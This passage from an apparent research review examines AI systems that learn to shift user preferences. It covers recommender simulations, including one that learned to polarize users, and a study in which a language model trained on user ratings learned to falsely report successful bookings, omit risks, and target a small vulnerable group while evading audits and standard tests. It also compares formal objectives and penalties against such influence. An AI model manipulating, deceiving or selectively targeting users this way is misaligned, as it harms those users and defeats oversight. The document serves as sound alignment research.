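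Some learners failed the test without any replacement step. Q-learning, a simple method that estimates the value of each action from experience, still cooperated in about 80–90% of rounds in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last move, so it tended to cooperate in rounds where earlier cooperation had already raised the reward. As a result, it overestimated the value of cooperating.

To remove the long-term incentive, the researchers moved each learner to a different copy of the game every round, so another learner benefited from its cooperation. Cooperation fell to nearly the level of ordinary learners in most settings, though it still reached 20% in some small populations with very frequent replacement.

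They also built a simulated news recommender that predicts what users will click. Users always become more interested in a topic shown in the top position, and they become more or less loyal to the service depending on how much they like the top article. Across 20 matched pairs of runs, population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. Within a few hundred steps, one type of user usually dominated the service.

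Some of this difference could reflect faster learning, so the researchers also compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Population-based training produced larger shifts than ordinary training above 60% accuracy and smaller ones at low accuracy. This suggests that only fairly good predictors exploited the incentive. The simulation is designed so that every recommender changes its users. The result therefore shows that a training method can increase the shift, but not how large the effect would be on a real service. Moving learners between environments did not solve the problem in this simulation.

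### A recommender that learned to polarize

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender with a long horizon. It made 30 recommendations to each user, each time choosing an article from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earned a reward when the user clicked. The five simulated users started with these probabilities of clicking:

| User | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
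|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

Articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. This rule simplifies findings that seeing a lot of content from political opponents can make people more partisan. The recommender could see its past recommendations and the resulting clicks, but not the users' preferences. It learned by table-based Q-learning, which converges on the best policy given enough training.

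Kasirzadeh and Evans then ran the trained recommender 10,000 times with each user. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session on centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's politics. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, although these users rarely clicked on them. It spent the second half on left-wing articles, which the users had become more likely to click. With right-wing users it did the reverse. It did not use this strategy on the centrist, and mostly recommended what that user already liked.

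A rough calculation shows how shifting a user's preferences can increase total clicks. Showing the strong-left user a right-wing article instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 clicks on average, so doing it seven times loses 2.1 clicks. The system recovers this loss if those seven articles raise the user's click rate by at least 14 percentage points for the last 15 recommendations.

Repeated training runs converged on the same strategy, and the recommender also used it on partisan users who were not in its training. But a much simpler policy earned a similar reward. It recommended at random for the first third of the session and then kept recommending whichever source had done best. This suggests that a service might lose little by avoiding deliberate polarization. The comparison is imperfect because the random recommendations include some opposing articles by chance, which polarizes users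 a little.

The simulation shows that a standard learning method can learn to influence preferences when it has an incentive to do so and the environment is small enough to explore thoroughly. It is weaker evidence about commercial recommenders, which have far more content to choose from and whose users' preferences also change for reasons outside the service.

### Language models trained on users' ratings

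*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found similar behaviour in language models. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to produce more of what the users liked.

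They used about 128,000 opening prompts in four kinds of conversation. Not all of them reward the model for changing the user's preferences:

| Conversation | What the model learned to do | What has to change in the user |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a chatbot therapist | Encourage harmful urges, such as drug use | Nothing, since the user already has the urge |
| Booking a trip when the booking tool fails | Say the booking worked, or discourage the trip | A belief, or the wish to travel |
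| Deciding whether to try something harmful | Leave out the risks | The decision, which affects later ratings |
| Discussing politics | Agree with extreme views | Nothing, since the user already holds them |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. Most of these conversations rewarded flattery or deception. Only the conversations with advice on harmful choices clearly rewarded the model for getting users to do something they were unsure about. In those, the simulated users enjoyed the harmful activity and gave higher ratings afterwards, a setup that Williams and colleagues call unrealistic. The therapy and politics conversations had only one exchange and the others had two, so the model did not need a long horizon to learn these behaviours.

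In the therapy setting, the researchers then made most users respond well to honest advice. The remaining users had backgrounds suggesting that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, and they rewarded it for encouraging their urges. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encourage their urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

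Such a small minority is enough because the model can treat the two groups differently. Suppose a thumbs-up is worth 1 and a thumbs-down −1. A model that encouraged everyone's urges would average 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 per conversation, so training would quickly discourage it. A model that encourages only the 2% gets their approval without losing anyone else's. Targeting so few users also makes the behaviour hard to find. If auditors test the model with 50 randomly chosen users, there is about a 36% chance that none of them is in the vulnerable group.

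The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Mixing safety examples into the training improved scores on such tests but barely reduced the harmful behaviour.

The main weakness of the study is that its users are simulated. Chen and colleagues found that simulated users on a video platform were more positive than real ones, and simulated patients may likewise be too easily pleased. Williams and colleagues reply that their result requires only a small share of real users to give such feedback. That seems plausible for flattery, but the study doesn't measure how many people would reward a chatbot for encouraging a harmful urge.

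### Incentives, learned behaviour and side effects

An influence incentive depends on the objective and on how people respond to the system, so an analyst can calculate whether one exists before training the system. Bob's case needed only arithmetic, but for a real service the analyst also has to estimate how people's preferences change. If that estimate is wrong, the calculation can show an incentive that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

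A system can have this incentive without having learned to exploit it. To test whether it has, Kasirzadeh and Evans propose comparing its policy with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two policies would choose differently in any situation, the real system "exploits" user tampering. With three evenings and a Bob who always stays natural, training should produce a system that does nothing. A system that shows the real Bob conspiracy content has therefore learned to use its influence over him.

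The comparison needs several training runs of each kind, because two runs can differ by chance. The results also need interpretation, because even a recommender that avoids clickbait to keep its readers' trust counts as exploiting user tampering. It makes different choices from one whose readers never lose trust.

If both versions of a system behave the same way and people's preferences still shift, the shift is a side effect. The one-step clickbait system is an example, because it would choose the same headline even if readers never became disillusioned.

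A company running a real service cannot stop users' preferences from responding to what they see, but it could vary the horizon or the tuning method while keeping the same measure of success, much as Krueger and colleagues did. If preferences shift more under longer horizons, even when the recommendations are equally accurate, an incentive to shift them becomes a more likely explanation.

A company can also check whether the recommender gives up clicks early to get more later, such as by showing a run of unpopular articles that later makes a user click more. A recommender might also show unpopular articles to find out what the user likes, but it should need to do so less as it learns more. The polarizing recommender instead showed most of its unpopular articles after it had identified the user's politics. This check can't find influence that increases clicks immediately, as clickbait does.

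If a system does not shift preferences, that is only weak evidence that it has no incentive to do so. Krueger and colleagues point out that a learner may fail to act on an incentive because of limited capacity, too little training or chance, and that a later version with the same objective may act on it. A language model's own explanations are not reliable evidence either. When Williams and colleagues let their trained models reason in a hidden scratchpad, some of the reasoning was consistent with deliberate manipulation, but most of it justified whatever behaviour training had rewarded.

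A shift can be harmful even if it is only a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues say that removing a system's incentive to control something makes the system safe only if that thing is "stable", meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to damage it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which comes apart when pressed in the right places but survives clumsy handling. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them. Carroll and colleagues are more doubtful and note that the simulated recommender in Farquhar and colleagues' paper did not appear to be stable. The 2026 trial on X also gives some reason for doubt, because the algorithmic feed shifted people's political attitudes within seven weeks, and nothing in the trial suggests that the algorithm was rewarded for the shift.

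## Choosing whose evaluation counts when preferences change

Anyone who calls a preference shift harmful is judging it from a particular point of view. Influenced Bob is glad the system showed him conspiracy content, while natural Bob would have hated it. A designer who wants a single best policy therefore has to decide which preference state to use when scoring each event. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that make this decision in different ways, and find that each one either rewards influence people may not want or leaves the system able to do very little.

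### Eight objectives

In the table below, r_θ(t) stands for R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}), the score of the transition at step t under preference state θ. Sums over t run from 0 to H − 1, and the system maximizes their expected value. EU_θ(π) is the expected total score under policy π when every step is scored using θ.

| Objective | What the system looks for |
|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The highest Σ r_{θ_t}(t) |
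| Final reward | The highest Σ r_{θ_H}(t) |
| Initial reward | The highest Σ r_{θ_0}(t) |
| Natural-shifts reward | The highest Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ under π_noop) · r_θ(t) |
| Constrained real-time reward | The highest Σ r_{θ_t}(t) among policies that give ξ^θ the same probabilities as π_noop |
| Myopic reward | The highest r_{θ_t}(t) at each step, ignoring later steps |
| Privileged reward | The highest Σ r_{θ*}(t), for a θ* that the designer picks |
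| ParetoUD | A Pareto-efficient policy among those with EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ |

A policy is unambiguously desirable (UD) if it scores at least as high as inaction under every reachable preference state. A policy is Pareto efficient among UD policies if no other UD policy scores higher under one preference state without scoring lower under another.

For Bob's three evenings, the objectives give these results:

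| Objective | Bob starts natural | Bob starts influenced |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Content every evening | Content every evening |
| Final reward | Content every evening | Content every evening |
| Initial reward | Nothing | Content every evening |
| Natural-shifts reward | Nothing | Content on the first evening, then nothing |
| Constrained real-time reward | Nothing | Nothing |
| Myopic reward | Nothing | Content every evening |
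| Privileged reward, natural Bob chosen | Nothing | Nothing |
| Privileged reward, influenced Bob chosen | Content every evening | Content every evening |
| ParetoUD | Nothing | Nothing |

Initial, natural-shifts and myopic reward all protect natural Bob, but not a Bob who already believes the conspiracy theories when the system starts interacting with him.

### Judging in the moment or in hindsight

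Real-time reward has the person living through a moment judge it, which seems right. But the system can influence what that person will prefer, as it does when it converts natural Bob.

The case for final reward is that people refine their wants over time and judge better in hindsight. But final reward gives the system even more freedom to influence them than real-time reward does. Under real-time reward, natural Bob's −100 counts against converting him, so conversion gives a higher total only over three or more evenings. Under final reward, that −100 doesn't count. Conversion gives a higher total even over a single evening, because Bob, once converted, scores that evening at 100, compared with 10 if the system had done nothing.

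Standard RLHF for language models resembles final reward because people rate a reply after reading it, when it may already have influenced their judgment. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why such training can reward flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information. This comparison treats each token (a short piece of text) as a step. If each whole reply is a step instead, RLHF resembles myopic reward.

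Both comparisons also assume that the system can identify the frame of mind behind each rating. In practice, the learned reward function probably mixes the judgements of many people in different frames of mind. It would then be a kind of privileged reward function that nobody chose.

A myopic system has no incentive to give up reward now to change someone for later gain. It can still change them by accident, as in the clickbait example. It is also less useful, since a tutoring system that optimizes only for the next minute has little incentive to set a hard exercise.

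### Lock-in

The initial reward objective scores a system using the preferences the person had at the start. The intuition is that the system has no incentive to change the person's later preferences if those preferences don't affect its score. A company might approximate this objective by learning what a user wants and then training a chatbot to satisfy those wants over long simulated conversations. If the user of a therapy chatbot initially endorsed an unhealthy way of thinking, the chatbot would keep encouraging it, even if the user would have come to question it on their own.

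Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in, adapting a term that writers on advanced AI have used for societies whose values get stuck. In the table, if Bob starts out influenced, the system locks him in by showing him content every evening. Suppose he also had a small chance of becoming natural on his own. If that happened, the system would show him the content again to convert him back, even though the natural Bob would object.

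Regularly updating the record of Bob's preferences might not help. If the company asks him each month what he wants, he will ask for more of the same, because its system has kept influencing his preferences. The original record may also be poor evidence of what he cared about. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) points out that alignment methods often rely on moral preferences collected in a single session, and that these preferences may be unstable. A system could therefore hold someone to an answer they would have changed the following week.

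Still, people sometimes want to be held to their earlier preferences. A system that maximizes initial reward would give Alice the refusals she asked for in January. Unlike Bob, she expected to change her mind and planned for it. But the formula for initial reward doesn't include whether the person asked to be bound.

### Derek, who wants to be a poet

Maximizing initial reward can also move a person away from the preferences that reward represents. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he never gets round to it. An AI assistant could motivate him, but if he takes up poetry, he will come to dislike being a poet.

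Suppose ambitious Derek scores a day of writing at 10 and a day without it at 0, while Derek the poet scores a day of writing at −10. As in Bob's case, the change takes effect after the first day. Over ten days, constant encouragement scores 100 by ambitious Derek's standards, so an assistant maximizing initial reward would choose it. By the scores Derek would give on each day, the total is 10 − 90 = −80. The assistant's choice doesn't depend on the poet's −10, so it would be the same if that score were −1,000.

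A similar thing happens to Charlie, who always drinks one unit of water less than his daily target, which starts at two. By his initial preferences, one unit scores −1 and two units score 0. Frightening him into aiming for three gets him to drink two. He then drinks the amount he originally wanted, but he is anxious and still short of his new target, and he now scores the result at −5.

Under real-time reward, the best policy leaves Derek alone, because he would be unhappy for most of his time as a poet. The best policy under final reward is stranger. It keeps him writing until the last step and then stops encouraging him, presumably so that his old ambition returns in time for the final evaluation and he scores his writing as highly as possible.

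Carroll and colleagues consider it acceptable to leave Derek alone and undesirable to push him, but they accept that readers may disagree. Readers could reasonably do so because Derek wanted to write even if it made him unhappy, so his later unhappiness does not show that the ambition was a mistake. If the assistant never encourages him, he avoids that unhappiness but never becomes a poet.

### Following the person's natural course

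Natural-shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by evaluating each step with the preferences the person would have had at that point without the system. If someone would have lost interest in football by June anyway, a recommender should stop treating them as a football fan by then. This works for gradual changes that would happen anyway, but it does not rule out influence. Derek would remain ambitious without the system, so natural-shifts reward uses his ambitious scores throughout, and a system maximizing it pushes him into poetry, just as it would under initial reward.

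Bob's case shows another weakness of natural-shifts reward. If he starts influenced and the system does nothing, he is influenced only on the first evening. A system maximizing natural-shifts reward therefore shows him conspiracy content that evening, for a reward of 100, and then stops, for a reward of 10 on each of the other two evenings. He spends one more evening as a conspiracy theorist than he would have if the system had done nothing. If the system makes a new plan every evening, it never stops showing the content, because each evening is the first of a new plan and Bob is still influenced when it begins.

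Constrained real-time reward closes this gap by ruling out every policy that changes the course of the person's preferences, then selecting the remaining policy with the highest real-time reward. The already influenced Bob gets no content and recovers at his natural pace. But if recovery would naturally take him a year and a good conversation could shorten it to a week, the constraint would rule out the conversation, along with most tutoring and therapy. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing is the only option left.

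Both objectives use the person's natural course as a standard, but it may not be a good one. Kanwal and Tran review feminist and critical race scholarship on how unequal power shapes what people want from work and care, and how much risk they will take. So even without the AI system, a person's preferences can be the product of other pressures. Kanwal and Tran also point to moral education and public health as areas where institutions change preferences on purpose and many people think they should.

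### Choosing one self in advance

Under privileged reward, the designer picks a preference state θ* and uses its scores throughout. This is hard to fault if the choice is right. Anyone who wants to protect Bob could choose natural Bob's preferences as θ*, whichever preference state he starts in.

Some philosophers and AI researchers have proposed using the evaluations of an ideal version of the person. For example, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested serving what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. But nobody has ever been in that state, so a designer would have to guess what scores a person in it would give, and would be tempted to guess familiar ones.

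Even if the designer evaluates outcomes by the right θ*, the person may not end up with those preferences, because the best policy serves the chosen self's wishes and does not necessarily preserve that self. For example, if the designer sides with ambitious Derek, the best policy turns him into someone who dislikes poetry.

### Improvements that every self accepts

Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow helpful influence without deciding which of a person's possible selves is right. They took the idea from game theory, where a deal meets the "participation constraint" if no party would be better off staying out. Here the parties are the person's possible selves, and staying out means having no AI system.

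Taylor is stuck choosing between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an AI system can persuade Taylor to take either path. As a cook, Taylor would prefer to have become a cook, and as a teacher, Taylor would prefer to have become a teacher. While stuck, Taylor likes both careers equally. The case is normatively ambiguous, but Taylor would consider staying stuck the worst result under all three sets of preferences. ParetoUD therefore allows the system to encourage either career, even though this would change Taylor's preferences.

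ParetoUD gives no reason to choose one career over the other, so the system might as well pick at random whether Taylor becomes a cook or a teacher. Carroll and colleagues mention that a voting rule or a rule for dividing gains could help. Many such rules would need the cook's and the teacher's scores to be on the same scale, which ParetoUD does not require.

The objective also gives every reachable self a veto. If Taylor could become a drifter who liked being stuck, the objective would rule out both careers. In Bob's case, natural Bob rejects any policy that includes even one evening of content, so the only option left is inaction. Many real products probably have at least one possible user who would object to whatever the product does.

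Carroll and colleagues stress that ParetoUD can be too cautious, but it can also be too permissive. In Charlie's case, it recommends frightening him into aiming for three units of water. This is probably because his anxiety depends on his target, so each self counts the same anxiety under every policy, and only the water affects the comparison. Since two units are better than one, every self approves, yet Charlie's own score for his situation falls from −1 to −5 a day. Carroll and colleagues say that the objective guarantees no harm to any self. That holds for each self's ranking of policies, but it does not cover the harm of being turned into a more anxious self.

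### Can the structure of the problem identify the right judge?

Diana's case with her AI trainer is mathematically the same as Bob's, so the table of his three evenings also applies to her, with "nudge" in place of "content". Initial reward, ParetoUD and the other objectives that protect natural Bob also leave Diana inactive. Real-time and final reward make her active but also convert Bob.

Carroll and colleagues imagine a single problem that starts at random in either Bob's situation or Diana's. They argue that if natural Bob and energized Diana are the right judges, any objective will go wrong in at least one of the two situations. This argument applies only to general rules, which use just the pattern of states, actions, transitions and rewards. A rule could avoid the problem by naming the cases, such as "use natural Bob's scores for conspiracy theories and energized Diana's for exercise".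 They accept that such a rule is easy to write for two toy examples. It would be much harder to write for a social media feed, which can affect a person's hobbies, politics and travel plans at once.

A critic can reply that the model should include the facts that distinguish the two cases. For example, conspiracy content gives Bob false beliefs, but exercise does not mislead Diana. She may also have installed the trainer app herself when she wanted to be pushed. Adding a variable for beliefs, or a third preference state for Diana when she installed the app, would break the symmetry between the cases.

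Carroll and colleagues doubt that designers could collect every such fact, and they answer that better measurement might not be enough. If there is no common scale for comparing different selves, even perfectly accurate reward functions for Bob and Diana could have the same numbers.

Designers can still use the facts they have, though they must decide what each one shows. Installing a fitness app is evidence that Diana wanted to be nudged, but the company can't infer from it whether she wanted a nudge on the evening after a funeral.

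### Philosophers on changing selves

Philosophers faced these questions before AI researchers did. Carroll and colleagues summarize several positions, of which Parfit's is the closest to their problem. He considered whether a person could evaluate a whole life from no particular time, and concluded that this is impossible in practice because people always judge from some moment within their lives.

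Parfit also described a "present-aim theory", under which people should act on their current aims and give no special weight to their future ones. Carroll and colleagues compare this to initial reward, perhaps with a system that makes a new plan at every step. Such a system would push Derek into poetry while he was ambitious, let him stop once he hated it, and push him again when the ambition came back. Each step would serve his aims at the time, but few people would want to live in this cycle.

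L. A. Paul is more sceptical, arguing, in Carroll and colleagues' summary, that people have no rational basis for choosing an experience that will change who they are. Edna Ullmann-Margalit makes a similar argument about big decisions, which change the standards a person uses to judge them. If they are right, no optimal policy exists for Bob or Derek, but some policies may still be better than others. Carroll and colleagues note that people help friends and children through such changes in ways most of us find acceptable, without any theory of what would be optimal.

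Richard Pettigrew thinks that such choices can be rational. He proposes that people take a weighted average of the utility functions of their past, present and future selves. In Bob's case, let w be the weight on influenced Bob and 1 − w the weight on natural Bob. Each evening then scores

- 10(1 − w) − 100w = 10 − 110w if the system does nothing, and
- −100(1 − w) + 100w = −100 + 200w if it shows the content.

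Showing the content wins if w is above about 0.35. With equal weights, Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist.

This method, like any that adds the two Bobs' numbers, depends on their scales. Halving influenced Bob's numbers raises the threshold to about 0.52, so equal weights now favour doing nothing. The weights therefore mean little until someone has decided how to compare the two Bobs' numbers.

Carroll and colleagues regard Pettigrew's theory as a significant step forward but raise two further problems. A person who sets new weights at every decision can make plans and later abandon them, even if the weights are reasonable. It is also unclear how to separate the weights from the utilities. Natural Bob's −100 may already include his opinion of how much a happy conspiracy theorist's enjoyment should count, in which case a weight would count that opinion twice.

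### When is a change legitimate?

Some philosophers instead ask whether the change itself was acceptable. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein propose that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off "as judged by themselves" afterwards. Influenced Bob would say he is better off, so his conversion passes. Pettigrew points out this weakness and suggests a stricter test, under which people must judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it. Carroll and colleagues see unambiguous desirability as a generalization of his test to whole policies. The stricter test rejects Bob's conversion, but it also rejects Diana's nudge, because she doesn't want it while she is tired.

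Bob and Diana give the same answers before and after their preferences change, so a test that separates them has to consider something else, such as how the change came about. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop abstract, argues that some changes in values are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes or prevent legitimate ones. Lock-in would often prevent legitimate changes, and a system that keeps someone from reconsidering their views can wrong them even if it never changes those views.

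One natural standard is how much the person directed the change. Someone who reads both sides of an argument and changes their mind has directed it more than someone whose feed quietly removed one side. The standard is less clear when people choose to restrict their future selves, as Alice freely did in January, knowing that she would object. That choice supports the assistant's refusal, but it leaves her no say when she later wants a burger.

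Researchers have begun to turn such ideas into criteria for real conversations. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models, distinguishes distorted value judgements from "genuine moral learning". A user who reflects on the model's view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that the result represents their own values counts as having learned, even if their position has changed. The study also does not count it as distortion when users discover values they already held or regret an action only because it turned out badly.

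These criteria would help with the most obvious cases, such as a user who adopts whatever the model says about right and wrong. They are weaker where influence has been most successful. Influenced Bob would also feel that his new views represented him, so that part of the test needs support from evidence of real reflection. The criteria also count only distortion from the AI's influence within the interaction under review, so they could miss a shift that builds up over a hundred individually harmless conversations.

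### Preferences about preferences

People also have preferences about what they want. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish she didn't. Kanwal and Tran place such higher-order preferences in the identity layer of their model, which includes people's views on which motives should govern their actions. Their framework aims for changes that people endorse on reflection, so it needs to represent these views.

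The DR-MDP cannot directly represent preferences about preference changes. Its reward R_θ(s, a, s′) scores an action and its effects on the outside world, but not the change from θ to θ′. Natural Bob's reward function can capture how much he hates conspiracy content, but it cannot separately score how much he would hate becoming a believer. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest letting reward functions score such changes. A designer could get the same effect by including enough information in the world state s to identify the person's preference state.

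This addition could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. Suppose tired Diana assigns a value of 150 to being energized at the next step but still scores the nudge itself at −100. Being nudged is then worth 50 to her, compared with 10 for being left alone. Energized Diana already prefers the nudge, so both versions of her agree and the ambiguity disappears. Natural Bob presumably does not want to become a conspiracy theorist, so the same addition would make him object more strongly.

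The economist David George built a theory of welfare on preferences of this kind. One objection is that higher-order preferences can change too, which seems to require a third level to judge the second, and so on. Carroll and colleagues report George's reply that most changes affect only first-order preferences. When second-order preferences do change, they can still serve as a standard as long as they do not change in step with the first-order ones. The smoker meets this condition because she still wishes she did not want cigarettes.

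Bob may not meet this condition. Conspiracy theorists are often proud of seeing through the official story, so his conversion could change what he wants to want as well as what he wants. An AI companion could have the same effect on a user who comes to want its company and then to like being someone who wants it. What the user said before installing it would be better evidence, but a designer who relies on that answer gives priority to the user's earlier preferences, and some users will have changed for good reasons.

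## Limiting and penalizing preference shifts

A designer who can't decide which version of a person's preferences to serve can still limit how far a system shifts them. In their 2022 paper on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues propose using "safe shifts", which are ways of changing over time that the designer has decided to trust. The designer then investigates large departures from the safe shift or penalizes the system for them. The designer doesn't have to say which changes are good, but still has to choose the safe shift, and that choice can matter more than the size of the penalty.

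### What to compare the person with

Suppose a student rates her interest in algebra at 40 out of 100 in September and 60 in December, after a term with an AI tutor. The size of the shift depends on the baseline:

| Baseline | Her interest in December under the baseline | Shift due to the AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Her initial preferences | 40 | +20 |
| Exercises chosen at random | 35 | +25 |
| No tutor | 30 | +30 |
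| A human tutor | 55 | +5 |

If a person's initial preferences are the baseline, any change in them counts as harm. Carroll and colleagues call this proposal "very crude", since people routinely change for reasons of their own. The record of the initial preferences may also be wrong. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that independent errors average out as a company collects more answers, but a systematic shift in the raters' state can persist. For example, if a food app always asks new users about their tastes just before lunch, surveying more users will not remove the effect of hunger.

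Training can then magnify the error. In an idealized form of RLHF, the policy maximizes learned reward minus a penalty of strength λ for departing from the original model. An error of δ in the reward difference between two replies multiplies their relative odds by e^(δ/λ). If δ is 0.2 and λ is 0.1, the odds change by a factor of about 7. The size of such errors in real systems is still unknown.

The 2022 paper uses a random recommender to approximate natural preference change. The ideal baseline would be how preferences would evolve if a person could see and take in all the available content and had full control over how they changed. Since nobody can do this, the paper uses random slates that match the overall mix of content. This removes the influence of the recommender's choices but not that of the catalogue. If 60% of the catalogue is game shows, the "natural" feed is also 60% game shows.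 The simulated users' preferences did drift under random recommendations, in the opposite direction from the one in which the engagement-maximizing recommender pushed them. The simulated users also had to pick something from every slate, whereas real people might close the app.

A baseline with no system at all treats whatever would have happened anyway as harmless. What would have happened is hard to determine for a popular product, because people without it would use a rival, and their friends would still be using the original. Carroll and colleagues (2024) acknowledge this difficulty and argue that designers should be especially careful about influence wherever "no system" is hard to define. The baseline also depends on when it starts. Someone who switches off X's algorithm still follows the accounts it led them to, so a baseline that begins that day treats part of the algorithm's earlier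 influence as natural. Kanwal and Tran add that a no-intervention baseline is not enough when a person's existing course involves addiction, discrimination or violence.

For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the system with a human tutor. This makes sense when people use a system because they want to change, but it leaves out any harm that human tutors also do. A human baseline can also hide much of a system's influence. In Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, AI systems moved opinions about 12.9 points further than a neutral chat did, but only 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. Using the debaters as the baseline therefore leaves out nearly two-thirds of the shift.

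### Turning distance into a penalty

Let x_t be the item a person picks at step t under policy π, u_t^π their preferences at that point, and u_t^safe the preferences they would have had on the safe course. The 2022 paper measures the distance between the two courses as

D(u^π, u^safe) = Σ_t E[ u_t^π·x_t − u_t^safe·x_t ].

This is the extra value the person places on their picks because their preferences moved away from the safe course. If a viewer now values game shows at 8 but would have valued them at 2 on the safe course, each game show he watches adds 6 to the total.

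D measures only tastes for things the person picks, so if a feed destroys someone's interest in opera and then never shows any, D doesn't count the loss. It can also be negative if the person values their picks less than they would have on the safe course. For both reasons, D is not a distance in the usual sense. Carroll and colleagues say designers could easily substitute another measure.

The penalized objective subtracts two distances from engagement, one from the person's initial preferences u_0 and one from their preferences under random recommendations, u_t^rnd:

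Σ_t E[ u_t^π·x_t ] − ν₁ D(u^π, u_0) − ν₂ D(u^π, u^rnd).

Each distance contains the engagement term, so engagement ends up with a weight of 1 − ν₁ − ν₂. Dividing by that weight gives the form the paper uses for training:

Σ_t E[ u_t^π·x_t + ν′₁ u_0·x_t + ν′₂ u_t^rnd·x_t ].

The penalty has become a weighted sum of three scores for the same picks. Carroll and colleagues describe this as hedging their bets about what a preference shift is worth. The division only works if ν₁ and ν₂ add up to less than 1. Above that, current enjoyment counts negatively, and the system gains by making people dislike what they watch. The experiments set both ν′₁ and ν′₂ to 1, which corresponds to ν₁ = ν₂ = 1/3. (The training pseudocode in the appendix adds the distance to the reward instead of subtracting it. This is presumably a slip, since it would reward shifts.)

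During training, the learned networks estimate all three sets of preferences. The last set is fairly easy to estimate because the random recommender shows everyone the same even mix. A human tutor reacts to the pupil, so using one as the baseline would also require a model of the tutor.

### What the penalty did in simulation

Carroll and colleagues tested the objective on their simulated users, whose choices become more predictable in one part of the preference circle. They first trained and scored four recommenders with full access to the users' true dynamics. The scores are totals, averaged over 1,000 runs:

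| Score | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement, by current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Combined | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Long-horizon training without a penalty raised engagement from 5.71 to 7.49 but lowered the combined score from 9.69 to 6.33. Adding the penalty brought engagement to 5.28 and the combined score to 16.05.

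Engagement falls by 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is lower than either myopic recommender achieved, although the paper calls the loss slight. The penalized myopic recommender does better than the unpenalized one in every row. However, the paper describes its behaviour as somewhat arbitrary because it does not plan for the later effects of its choices, so the gain might not carry over to other settings.

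The combined score includes the terms that the penalized recommenders were trained to increase, so a high score shows that the training worked but is much weaker evidence that users are better off. The penalized long-horizon recommender still beats the unpenalized one when both safe-shift scores are given a fraction w of the weight on engagement, as long as w is above about 0.18. A more independent test would measure something outside the objective, such as whether people later approve of how their tastes have changed.

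A real company would have to train on the learned user model instead of the true dynamics. The researchers tried this with both long-horizon recommenders:

| Long-horizon recommender trained on the learned model | True engagement | True combined score | Estimated combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 6.40 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| With penalty | 5.48 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalized recommender did almost as well as the one trained on the true dynamics. The estimates again ranked the two recommenders correctly but made the unpenalized one look better than it was. One plausible explanation is that the penalty kept users near preferences that the training records covered, where the learned model was more accurate.

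The setting favoured the method. The recommenders chose among only six kinds of slate, and the researchers designed the environment so that a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift preferences. They expect real people's preferences to change in more complicated ways, partly through beliefs about the world, and warn that learning those dynamics might take much more data.

### How large the weight has to be

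Bob's case shows what the weight does. The arithmetic here is this report's own, since the 2022 paper came out before Bob's case did. Put the same weight ν on the initial and natural terms, where ν plays the part of ν′₁ and ν′₂. Bob starts natural and would stay natural without the system, so both terms use natural Bob's scores. Over H evenings, the totals are

- 100H − 200 − 200νH for showing conspiracy content every evening, and
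- 10H + 20νH for doing nothing.

Constant influence therefore wins when

ν < (90 − 200/H) / 220.

No mixed plan beats the better of these two. The weight needed to protect Bob rises with the planning horizon, from about 0.11 over three evenings to 0.32 over ten, and approaches 0.41 in the limit. At a weight of 0.2, the system leaves him alone if it plans for up to four evenings and converts him if it plans for five or more. A designer who tuned the weight in a short pilot would not see this change.

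The experiments' weight of 1 is well above the threshold of 0.41, but that threshold depends on how much influenced Bob enjoys the content. If he rated it at 1,000 instead of 100, the long-run threshold would be 4.5. Any fixed weight can therefore be too low if the system can make people enthusiastic enough.

If Bob starts out influenced, no weight lets him recover. From the second evening on, the initial term adds 100ν to the content's value and the natural term subtracts 100ν. Only his current enjoyment is left, so the system keeps showing him the content. If the designer dropped the initial term, then with a long horizon, a weight above about 0.82 on the natural term would let him recover.

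Too large a weight ν instead harms Derek, the reluctant poet. Ten days of constant encouragement score −80 by his feelings at the time and 100 on each of the other two terms. The total is −80 + 200ν, compared with 0 for leaving him alone, so encouragement scores higher once ν exceeds 0.4. At ν = 1, it scores 120 higher. Once he dislikes writing, D is negative, so the penalty becomes a bonus for making him write.

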